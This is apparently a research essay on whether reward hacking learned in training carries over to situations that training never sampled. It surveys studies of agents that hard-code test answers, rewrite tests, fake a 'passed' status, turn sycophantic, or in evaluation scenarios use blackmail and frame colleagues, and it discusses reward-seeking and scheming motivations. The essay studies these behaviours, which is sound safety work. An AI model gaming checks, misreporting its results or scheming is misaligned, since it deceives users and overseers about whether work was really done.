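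Their Theorem 2 shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the same set of levels. This follows because the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy could therefore play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst distribution, and therefore on any other.

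The bound in Theorem 2 doesn't depend on α, the share of distinguishing situations in training. With ε = 2%, it guarantees a loss in deployment of at most 0.02, whereas Theorem 1 allowed more than 0.8. But Theorem 1 only requires training to come within ε of perfection on an average task, while Theorem 2 requires this on the hardest tasks an adversary can find. That is much harder to achieve, and Theorem 2 assumes the training algorithm achieves it.

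The guarantee also weakens when the policy can't see everything that matters about the level. Suppose two projects look identical, but one has a hidden requirement that makes the right fix for the other wrong. No policy can do well on both, so the adversary can always produce some regret by mixing them. Once the policy's regret on easier tasks is below that amount, this kind of training gives it no incentive to improve on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound for this case and mention a refinement of the method that could handle it.

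Choosing levels by regret works better than choosing those with the lowest scores. When the team chose by lowest score in Cheese in the Corner, the adversary filled most of its collection with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In most runs about 80% of the levels were unsolvable, and the agents learned almost nothing, even about ordinary levels. Choosing by regret doesn't favor unsolvable mazes, because they have zero regret when no policy could do better.

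#### How well the search works

The team tested two existing algorithms. One keeps a collection of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes small random changes to those levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, so once it finds a rare level, it produces many variants of it. In Cheese in the Corner, both worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. With exact regret values, the algorithm that edits levels was robust in all three mazes, even when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing.

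Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score for each level. That score could be calculated for small mazes, but a developer would have to estimate it for realistic tasks. The general-purpose estimate in these experiments was the highest score the agent had ever achieved on each level. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was so poor that the more sophisticated algorithm did worse than ordinary training. An agent that wastes time on keys seldom gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate stays low, the regret looks small, and the adversary concentrates on the wrong levels.

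The adversary also needs a way to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so the agent learned the wrong goal if none of the original levels had cheese away from the corner. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, training succeeded even if the original levels included no distinguishing levels. Those edits put the missing situations into training, so the result is consistent with the weak version of the coverage argument. Theorem 2 also doesn't apply to situations the adversary can't choose. For example, an adversary that can only rearrange open-source projects will not produce a live customer database.

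An earlier DeepMind project found failures much faster by searching for them than by testing at random. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more than the agent had in training. The team instead trained a second network to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall, and tested the agent on those with the highest predicted risk. This typically found a fall within 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. For a simulated car, the search found crashes about 198 times faster.

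The researchers trained the predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, because the finished agent couldn't provide enough examples of failure. This works if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors, but it may not work for an exploit that only a more skilled agent can carry out. Developers can add the situations that such a search finds back into training, which makes a one-in-100,000 event common there.

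#### When the reward is wrong in rare situations

A fall is easy to recognize, and in the mazes the reward always went to the mouse that reached the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that training reliably rewards the intended goal in situations that distinguish it from a proxy. They add that real reward functions may well be wrong in these unusual cases.

This assumption fails by definition for proxy exploits. Suppose the developer can't afford reviewers and rewards the coding agent for passing tests. An honest agent has a regret of 1 on a project whose test rejects the correct fix, so the adversary will supply more such projects until the agent learns to special-case the tests. If the adversary estimates regret from the highest score so far, one lucky exploit is enough for it to classify a project as one where the agent should be doing better.

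Theorem 2 still holds if the flawed reward replaces the correct one, and it then guarantees a policy that earns nearly the maximum proxy reward on every possible mix of the available projects, including mixes that ordinary training would hardly ever sample. Wherever an exploit clearly outscores every honest solution, that policy must use the exploit most of the time. A more effective search for rare situations would therefore spread proxy exploits more widely, unless the developer first corrected the scores. The search can also help with those corrections, because it lists projects where some attempt scored much higher than the agent usually does. A reviewer could start by checking how those attempts passed.

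## What decides behavior where training gave no score?

Even a good search for rare situations misses some. Suppose twenty kinds of situation never come up while the coding agent trains, and in each it could either exploit a flaw or work honestly. Then 2^20, or about a million, policies behave identically in training and earn the same reward. Only one of them is honest in all twenty situations. Training still produces a single policy, so something other than reward must determine which one.

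A network uses the same parameters for all twenty choices, so an agent that games checks in one new situation will probably game them in several others. We could infer from the count that the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being honest throughout only if the choices were independent, like separate coin flips.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one answer over another that fits its data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that logic alone forces no relationship between cases a learner has seen and cases it hasn't. Every prediction about unseen cases therefore depends on some inductive bias. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no bias is best for every possible problem. A method that generalizes well does so because its bias happens to suit the problems people give it.

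Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, isolated the effect in a small language model. They trained it on strings like "aabb", which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings like "abaa", which break the second rule and therefore never occur in training. The model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's. It matched the numbers for 43.7% of such openings, up from none before training, although the training loss did not reward this.

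They trained two more models, one with extra examples that encouraged this behavior and one with extra examples that discouraged it. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but their success rates on the broken ones differed widely, so a developer could not have told them apart by that loss alone.

### Where the preferences come from

Neural networks tend to fit their data with simple functions, which is a common explanation of why they generalize. This simplicity bias can be changed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes doing so by learning new activation functions, the small formulas that a network applies at each of its units, and this improved generalization on particular datasets. What counts as simple also depends on what the network already represents. A model trained on billions of sentences about what people want may need to learn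 very little more to "do what the user wants", even though "make the checks pass" looks simpler.

Training may also favor speed. When a habit and a long chain of reasoning lead to the same fix, the habit takes fewer steps. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has learned to imitate human writing, so much of the model's behavior in situations far from its training tasks may still come from that imitation.

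The order of training and the similarity between situations matter too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured both in agents that navigate small mazes. Each agent earned reward for reaching one object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had only this stage of training, and 96 had a second stage with a second goal. The goals came in three colors and four shapes. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had a color or shape that had never been a goal.

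Nothing in training constrained these choices, yet they were close to a consistent ranking. Brown and Young used each agent's choices on three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. But the agents typically did not pursue most of the objects, and they pursued more of them if their training goals had included a larger number of distinct features.

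The agents usually followed shape more than color. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but an exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which preferred red objects to diamonds. Old goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature. When trained on a red cross, an agent that already sought red objects learned to value crosses much less than a new agent did, presumably because following the color already earned the reward.

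Brown and Young summarized these effects in a formula. If an agent starts with no preferences, training on a goal g gives another object h this share of g's value:

φ(h)·M·φ(g) / φ(g)·M·φ(g)

Here φ lists an object's color and shape, and M is a table of how strongly the network connects each pair of features. With the values Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring 25%. A blue ring, which shares neither feature, gets −13%. The same kind of similarity spread the exploit from Python projects to Java projects in the two-weight example, but here they estimated it from behavior.

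The full version of the formula uses 57 fitted numbers to describe all 298 agents in a larger set, and it correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs. Accuracy is 77.3% when the formula uses only the last training stage and 87.1% when it uses every stage but not their order, so most of what an agent's training history adds to the accuracy doesn't depend on the order of the stages. These results cover one network design, one algorithm and one run per training sequence, all in mazes. The preference for shape is typical of image-processing networks and is weak evidence about language models.

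### Three motivations that fit the same rewards

A coding agent might learn something more abstract than a preference for crosses. Mallen tries to work out the possibilities with the behavioral selection model, which treats the agent as a collection of computational patterns that gain or lose influence over its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen it. If a pattern favors actions that the agent expects to bring about some result, Mallen calls it a motivation to seek that result.

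To predict which motivations do well, Mallen traces causes and effects. The agent's actions determine the test results, the test results determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when the company deploys the agent. That influence then has effects on the world. An agent can score as well as possible while wanting things at quite different points along this chain:

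- It may seek reward, or seek to keep its influence. Mallen calls such agents fitness-seekers.
- It may have a long-term goal that it can pursue only if training and testing leave it in place. Mallen calls such agents schemers.
- It may have a patchwork of narrower drives, each active in some contexts, which together produce high-scoring behavior.

Suppose the company with the live database asks the agent to repair a nightly job whose result appears in the status table and on the dashboard.

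| Motivation | Likely behavior at the company |
|---|---|
| Fixing what the user wants fixed | Repairs the job |
| Seeking reward | Writes "passed" if it expects a grader to look only at the dashboard; hard to predict if it expects no grader |
| Seeking a long-term goal | Repairs the job while that keeps it in use; takes an opportunity to gain lasting power if the risk seems worth it |
| Patchwork of drives | Depends on which drive the situation activates, perhaps "turn failing checks green" or "find the faulty line" |

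A deployed reward-seeker may have no reward to seek. In *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from Redwood Research, Mallen accepts that its behavior is then ambiguous, but thinks it may well act as though it were still in training, since it can't rule that out.

Even fitness-seekers with different goals can behave the same in training. When an episode ends in a single reward, as the coding agent's do, an agent that cares about the whole episode's reward will act like one that cares only about the credit for its current action. They would behave differently if one action could gain reward at the expense of later ones. Mallen also describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward inside a sealed environment. A model that seeks reward should accept if it believes the offer, while one that seeks influence should decline, because developers might withdraw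 a model that accepts.

Mallen's three motivations don't include the intended one, fixing what the user wants fixed, because a flawed reward, such as a test that rejects correct fixes, puts it at a disadvantage. Training could still produce it, because inductive biases also affect the outcome and real training stops well short of the highest possible reward. Mallen compares the model to Bayesian inference, where the result depends on each hypothesis's prior plausibility as well as its fit to the evidence. The inductive biases correspond to prior plausibility.

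The biases also favor different outcomes. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler than a patchwork, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes it more likely that training produces one of them. But a schemer has to keep reasoning that good scores serve its long-term goal. If that reasoning never changes its behavior in training, the reasoning may disappear and leave an agent that simply seeks reward. Narrow habits are faster than either scheming or seeking reward. Mallen doesn't claim to know which consideration prevails, and nobody has measured their relative strength in a frontier model.

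*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides some evidence about reward-seeking, however. A model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that seeks to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. The paper separates them by further training the model on artificial documents that lead it to believe the grader rewards behavior that conflicts with what users or developers want. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, often followed the grader's supposed preference, and did so more as training went on. For another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33% in the original and 86% in a version that had learned to exploit rewards.

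There is also evidence for patchworks. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched for ordinary prompts that triggered the wrong habit in models released in late 2025. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 answered a message containing several "if" sentences with a Python program. The paper traced similar failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to accidental patterns in that data. Rewording the prompts reduced the failure rates only slightly, so the habits were fairly stable. But an automated search had selected the original prompts because they caused failures, so the results don't show how often users would encounter them.

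The two findings are compatible, because a model may seek the grader's approval when something in the situation reminds it of a grader, and otherwise act out of habit.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Training a model on one kind of cheating can change its behavior in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. Jose and Stastny repeated the training four or five times in most conditions.

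They then tested the models in settings unrelated to the coding tests. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a human colleague for a legal violation to gain more responsibility. An automated auditor also held conversations designed to provoke misconduct. In runs where the model learned to cheat on the coding tests, misconduct in these other settings rose at about the same time, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

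This link broke when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to. Models trained with and without these instructions exploited the same tests for the same rewards but generalized differently. The rewards therefore underdetermined how this 70-billion-parameter model behaved elsewhere, and a sentence or two of context made the difference. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by another team found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested, so the remedy isn't dependable.

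They also tried to change the model's attitude in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. So a model's stated opinion of an exploit can be a poor guide to how learning the exploit will affect it. This is also a reason for some caution about the o3 result, which relies on the same technique for changing beliefs but measures the model's actions rather than its statements.

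How far such effects reach depends heavily on how closely a new prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, then asked unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When the team asked the same questions but told the models to write their answers as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%, even with only 20% insecure code.

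In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

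These models learned from example answers, without any reward, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning. They still give the strong version of the coverage argument some support, since most of the bad behavior stayed close to the training data. But a developer would not have chosen the kind of closeness that affected the network's behavior. For the network, requiring the answer to be a Python string brought a question about money closer to the training data, even though it didn't make the question a programming task. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 with the instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and some of the unwanted behavior came back when they told the model never to adopt one.

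### Exploits that carry over

Misconduct in general is not the same as a proxy exploit, and an agent that does badly in a new situation may not be exploiting anything. Suppose the coding agent learned in training to hard-code the answers that tests expect. At the company with the database, three quite different things could go wrong:

- **It repeats a familiar exploit.** The company's project has tests like those in training, and the agent hard-codes their answers.
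- **It pursues the learned proxy by new means.** There are no tests, but there is a dashboard, and the agent writes "passed" in the status table. It never did this in training, but it did learn to satisfy whatever checks its work.
- **It lacks the skill.** The agent tries to repair the job, misunderstands the database and leaves it broken.

A customer who sees only the broken job can't tell these cases apart. One way to distinguish them is to explain the fault and let the agent try again. An agent that lacked the knowledge should now repair the job, whereas one whose goal was a green dashboard has no reason to change it. Only the first two cases are proxy exploits, and both are transferred exploits, meaning that rewards in other situations produced them. A newly selected exploit is one that the reward in the situation itself helped to produce. The weak version of the coverage argument rules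 out newly selected exploits in unsampled situations, and the strong version must also rule out transferred ones.

Experiments show that training can't optimize behavior in situations it never samples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that it always passed. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzle. The team also tried fine-tuning models first, on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. Reinforcement learning then drove Qwen2.5-7B to cheat in 96% of its attempts, although Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever did.

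Next they tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Training had not included these problems, so it had never rewarded cheating on them. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a version specialized in code. For a third model, Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

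Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward, because Qwen2.5-7B cheated by overriding the test in the puzzle and by hard-coding answers on HumanEval. That would make it a case of new means. This evidence is a bit weaker than it sounds, since hard-coding was the only kind of cheating their monitor looked for on HumanEval, and the untrained models already did it occasionally. The rates could also rise if training made honest solutions less likely to pass, because failed solutions don't count. But the more the team penalized cheating on the puzzle, the less Qwen2.5-7B cheated on HumanEval, with the rate falling from 38% to 15%. So the rewards on the puzzle were at least part of the cause.

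Exploits can also spread to less similar tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding rewards raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. But a detector trained on one exploit and tested on another did only slightly better than chance when either exploit was code gaming. A developer with a good detector for the exploit that training rewarded could therefore miss another exploit that emerged as a result.

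### Why skill can transfer without the goal

There are reasons to expect an agent's abilities to keep working in situations where it no longer pursues the intended goal, which makes the strong version more dangerous than if both failed together. Reading error messages, keeping track of files and predicting what a command will do help with almost every task, under almost any reward. These abilities are useful for both fixing a bug and fooling a test, so even flawed rewards strengthen them. Rewards teach the intended goal specifically only in tasks where pursuing some other goal would score worse. The agent that ran past the moved coin in CoinRun had practiced jumping over obstacles in every training level, but it had never needed to pursue the coin rather than the right-hand end to get the reward.

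An agent in a new situation can also correct mistakes of skill as it works. If it uses the wrong command for the company's database, it gets an error message and can try another. But if it has the wrong goal, such as turning the dashboard green, nothing in its surroundings indicates a mistake when it succeeds. A user could object, but that helps only if the agent already cares what the user wants.

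The line between skill and goal isn't always clear. Mallen points out that an agent rewarded for hard-coding the answer to a faulty test might come to believe that developers want hard-coded answers, rather than come to want them itself. An agent with the false belief and an agent with the desire would behave the same in training. At the company, telling the agent that nobody wants hard-coded answers should stop the one with the false belief, but it might not stop the one that wants them.

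### What a transferred exploit lacks

The coverage argument remains strongest for exploits that have to fit a situation closely. Suppose an exploit works only if the agent gets ten yes-or-no details right, and it has to guess each one because nothing it has learned or can see helps. On average, one attempt in 1,024 will succeed. Training on the situation would probably produce and reinforce a success within a few thousand attempts, but outside training the agent may get only one attempt.

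We should therefore expect transferred exploits to be rarer and cruder than those training selected directly. Khalifa and colleagues' results fit this. Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its attempts at the puzzle, but in only 38% of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests and 14% of those on a harder set of LeetCode problems. The puzzle figure covers all attempts, but counting only passing solutions could not lower it. Rewriting the puzzle's test worked for any puzzle, whereas the hard-coded answers on HumanEval worked only for the tests the model could see, so a developer who kept a few tests hidden would catch most of them.

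But transferred exploits don't have to be cruder. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports on models trained by reinforcement learning to find loopholes in regulations. Models trained directly on two sets of invented rules found about 52% of the loopholes in each (their recall). A model trained only on real, historical regulations had never earned a reward on the invented rules, yet its recall was more than 15 percentage points higher on both sets. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several saved versions of the model.

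The model could read the rules, unlike the ten hidden details. Training had rewarded it for searching for loopholes in one set of regulations after another, so it could work out the loopholes in a new set from the text instead of guessing.

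## Does broad training defeat the argument?

The model that found loopholes in invented regulations had practiced on many sets of real ones. Developers now train agents at a much larger scale, on hundreds or thousands of simulated software projects, websites and databases. Such broad training could undermine the coverage argument in four ways. It leaves fewer situations unsampled and favors strategies that work everywhere over habits that work in one place. It can also produce agents that learn and plan while they act. Finally, developers can feed episodes from real use back into training, which turns unsampled situations into sampled ones.

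### More of deployment inside training

Suppose training covers the kinds of situation that make up 90% of customers' requests to the coding agent, and the developer widens it to cover 99%. The weak version of the argument still holds for the unsampled 1%, which is 10 million of every billion uses. The strong version becomes less reassuring even if it is true, because exploits that stay within the training distribution can now turn up in 99% of the agent's work.

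Breadth also improves results in situations that training still leaves out. An early example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) compares two policies for turning a block to requested positions. Engineers chose how much to vary the simulated physics for one policy, while an algorithm widened the variation for the other as it improved. After equal training time, the two did about equally well in simulation. On the real hand, the policy with wider training averaged 13.3 successful turns in a row and the other averaged 2.7, in ten trials each.

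The network that located the Rubik's cube in camera images shows the effect even more clearly. When OpenAI trained it without varying the look of the simulated images, its error in judging the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With varied images, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in 16 video games with program-generated levels, then tested them on new levels. Agents with small training sets did much better on the levels they had practiced than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. But the new levels came from the same generator, so the test covered only the mildest kind of unsampled situation. If the coin in CoinRun, one of the 16 games, is always at the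 right end, training on thousands of levels with different obstacles teaches an agent nothing about coins in unusual places.

Recent work has found similar gains for language-model agents. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, built 1,978 training environments, each with a database and a set of tools. The average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) found steady improvement on unseen tool-use tasks as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85. The second gain was smaller, but it came from adding only ten environments, so it is weak evidence of diminishing returns. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests outside its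 training domain than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The two training sets differed in source as well as variety, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated several kinds of variety. It measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a formula in which each kind of data removes part of the error. If the exponent for one kind is α, doubling that data multiplies its part of the error by 2^−α.

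| What training adds | Exponent | Reduction in its part of the error from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds, such as another code repository, app or website | 0.44 | 26% |
| New tools, rules or checks within the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| New tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15 to 17% |
| More attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| New starting conditions with the same tools and rules | 0.07 | 5% |

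He and colleagues stand by the order of the exponents rather than their exact values, and their models had at most 14 billion parameters. In one comparison, they kept the number of software environments at 64. An agent trained on 64 variants of a single repository solved 18.0% of tasks in repositories it had never seen, while one trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. A pool with many environments can therefore still be narrow. One of theirs had 128 software environments but only 11 repositories.

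All of these experiments measured success at the intended task, so they show that breadth helps skills transfer to unsampled situations, but not whether it does the same for exploits. The best direct evidence on exploits still comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who found carryover from a single puzzle to ordinary programming problems.

### If almost every input is new

A critic could object that the coverage argument proves too much. The coding agent's situation is all the text it can see, and after a few commands that text is almost certainly unique, so training will have sampled almost none of the situations the agent meets in deployment. If training couldn't affect behavior in unsampled situations, it wouldn't help the agent fix new bugs, but it clearly does.

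There is a geometric form of this point. In 2021 the researchers Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that in high dimensions a new input almost never lies among the training inputs, in the sense of falling inside the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each input is a list of d independent numbers, and training has n inputs. The new input's first number lies within the range seen in training unless it is the highest or lowest of all n + 1 values, so the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1). The chance that all d numbers lie within their ranges is

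((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d

With 1,000 training inputs, the chance that a new input falls within the training range on every number is 99.8% for a single number but about 2 in a billion for 10,000 independent numbers, the size of a small black-and-white image. The new input is even less likely to fall inside the smallest convex shape containing the training inputs. The pixels of a real image are not independent, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but the effect is still why "between the training examples" poorly describes where networks succeed.

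The weak version of the argument is only that the reward at a new input has no influence on the parameters, however well the agent handles that input. This can be true even if training affects behavior on new inputs, so the objection does not refute it.

But the weak version is much less useful if it applies to nearly everything an agent will meet, because it then doesn't help a developer decide which situations to worry about. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) separates out-of-sample error, such as error on an undrawn bug, from out-of-distribution error, such as error on the live customer database. When the developer draws 20,000 of 50,000 bugs at random, each bug has a 40% chance of being drawn, so a change to its reward could have affected the policy in 40% of possible runs, compared with none for the database.

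The weak version is therefore true for a bug that training never sampled, but it gives no reason to expect fewer exploits. It matters more for the database, because no possible training run could have used the reward there.

The answer also depends on how one describes a situation. The exact text of the bug is new, but training has included other Python bugs with visible tests. The agent's behavior depends on which situations the network treats as alike, and a developer can't determine that from a list of training tasks.

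### One strategy for many kinds of task

Narrow habits are efficient when an agent sees the same kind of task many times. Suppose a training run has 50,000 attempts. A habit suited to one kind of task scores 0.9 on average, but the agent needs 200 attempts at that kind of task to learn it and scores 0.1 until then. A general strategy, such as finding out how someone will check the work and satisfying that check, scores 0.7 on every kind of task. If training has five kinds of task with 10,000 attempts each, habits average 0.88, which is better than the general strategy's 0.7. If it has 1,000 kinds with 50 attempts each, the agent has too few attempts to learn any habit, so it scores 0.1 trying to learn them and 0.7 with the general strategy.

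Mallen describes how training could come to favor the general strategy. Sometimes an agent enters a training environment where it has no habit yet but knows what would score well. The update then strengthens the broad motivation behind its choice. Training reinforces that motivation in every such environment, but reinforces a narrow habit only in the habit's own environment. Mallen compares this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing each document, because general patterns help with more documents.

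Agents trained without enough variety can fail to generalize. Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on levels in a fixed order, so every episode began with the same level. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but randomizing the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Working out what the user wants and doing it would be just as general a strategy as satisfying whatever check is in place. If every check is sound, both strategies earn full reward, and broad training doesn't favor either. If some checks are flawed, satisfying the check earns more. Rewarding that strategy is a problem for the strong version of the argument, which needs exploits not to generalize, because an agent that looks for the check in any task will also look for it at the company with the database. The weak version is unaffected, because rewards in other situations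 produced the strategy.

Mallen cautions that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as test suites and one fixed model that grades answers. A patchwork of motivations, one for each kind, could then earn the highest possible reward, however many tasks there were. Dong and colleagues' 1,978 environments, for example, used only two kinds of reward: a language model graded the work against a list of criteria, or a script checked the answer or the state of the database. One drive to satisfy graders and another to pass scripts might have been enough. So training on many environments may favor a single strategy less strongly than their number suggests.

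### Learning and planning during an episode

Some kinds of variety require an agent to learn while it acts. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality* gives the example of a simulated robot that must move under different strengths of gravity but observes only the current positions and speeds of its joints. The best movement depends on the strength of gravity, which a single observation doesn't reveal, so a policy without memory can't be best under both strong and weak gravity. With memory, a policy can infer the strength of gravity from the results of its earlier movements.

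OpenAI's robot hand learned to do something like this. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip was slower again and the following ones sped up. The parameters never changed during these tests. The memory also held information about the cube. A small network that used the memory to predict whether the cube was larger than average did little better than chance at the start of an episode, but later it was right more than 80% of the time.

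In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent in a 3D world with changing and sometimes hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and new objects take their place. The agent kept its memory across several attempts at the same task. Its score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks, again without any change to its parameters. It tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated that solution more efficiently. An agent trained from a pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than one trained from a pool of 200 million.

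In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to do this. The model gets up to three attempts at a task and writes a reflection after each failure. Training gives an early attempt some credit for later success, so the model is rewarded for failures that help it succeed later. If success earns 1, a failed first attempt gets credit of up to 0.6 when the second attempt succeeds and up to 0.36 when only the third does. This method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on simulated shopping, with the same number of attempts per update.

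In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) gave agents a neural memory that can train while they act, and the agents succeeded in over half of their attempts at held-out simulated robot tasks. In such a system, the point at which training ends depends partly on how we define training.

#### Why variety may favor planning

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argued that varied environments should also favor policies that search for good actions at runtime. In their toy model, an environment has N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total amount P of optimization to spend. It can tune the policy for each version, or it can spend f(x) on giving the policy the ability to do an amount x of searching for itself. Tuning has to cover all N versions, but a policy can use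 its whole search ability on whichever version it is in. The best choice of x maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 versions, the best x is 5, and nearly all of the policy's performance comes from tuning, which contributes 997.5. With 100 versions, the best x is 50 and tuning contributes 75. With 1,000 versions, the best x is 100, which spends everything on search.

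The model exaggerates the pressure toward search, because real tasks have a lot in common. Learning to read error messages in one project helps in the next, so tuning is spread less thinly than in the formula. But whatever the numbers, a searching policy can adjust to a new situation immediately, while training can only change the policy afterwards.

#### Exploits that an agent finds for itself

Suppose the coding agent can't repair the company's nightly job. It reads the dashboard's code, sees that the color depends on one entry in the status table, and writes "passed" there. It could do this without having practiced anything much like it, because it needed only the ability to read code and predict what a change will do, and a motivation to turn the dashboard green.

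Learning during the episode makes even closely fitted exploits possible. The agent had almost no chance of finding the exploit with ten yes-or-no details because it had one attempt and no information. If it can retry and see which details were wrong each time, it needs at most two attempts. If it sees only whether the whole exploit worked, it may need 1,024 attempts, which is still feasible for a program that can run a command every second.

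The weak version still holds, strictly speaking, because the agent's parameters came from other situations and nothing at the company changes them. But feedback in a new situation can still shape what the agent does there, which the weak version might seem to rule out. A dashboard that turns green after one edit and stays red after another can steer the agent within minutes. This weakens the strong version more, because its best remaining cases are exploits that an agent couldn't find without practice.

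The evidence for this is indirect. The robot hand, DeepMind's agent and Jiang and colleagues' model all adapted to complete their intended tasks, so they show that training can produce the necessary ability but not that agents will use it to cheat. The model trained on regulations is closer to direct evidence, but its training explicitly rewarded it for finding loopholes.

### When deployment feeds back into training

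Developers can also record what their agents do for customers and train on similar tasks. If a developer notices that the agent wrote "passed" in the status table, they can train the next agent on databases with status tables. The weak version of the argument was true of the old agent in that kind of situation, but it no longer applies to the new one.

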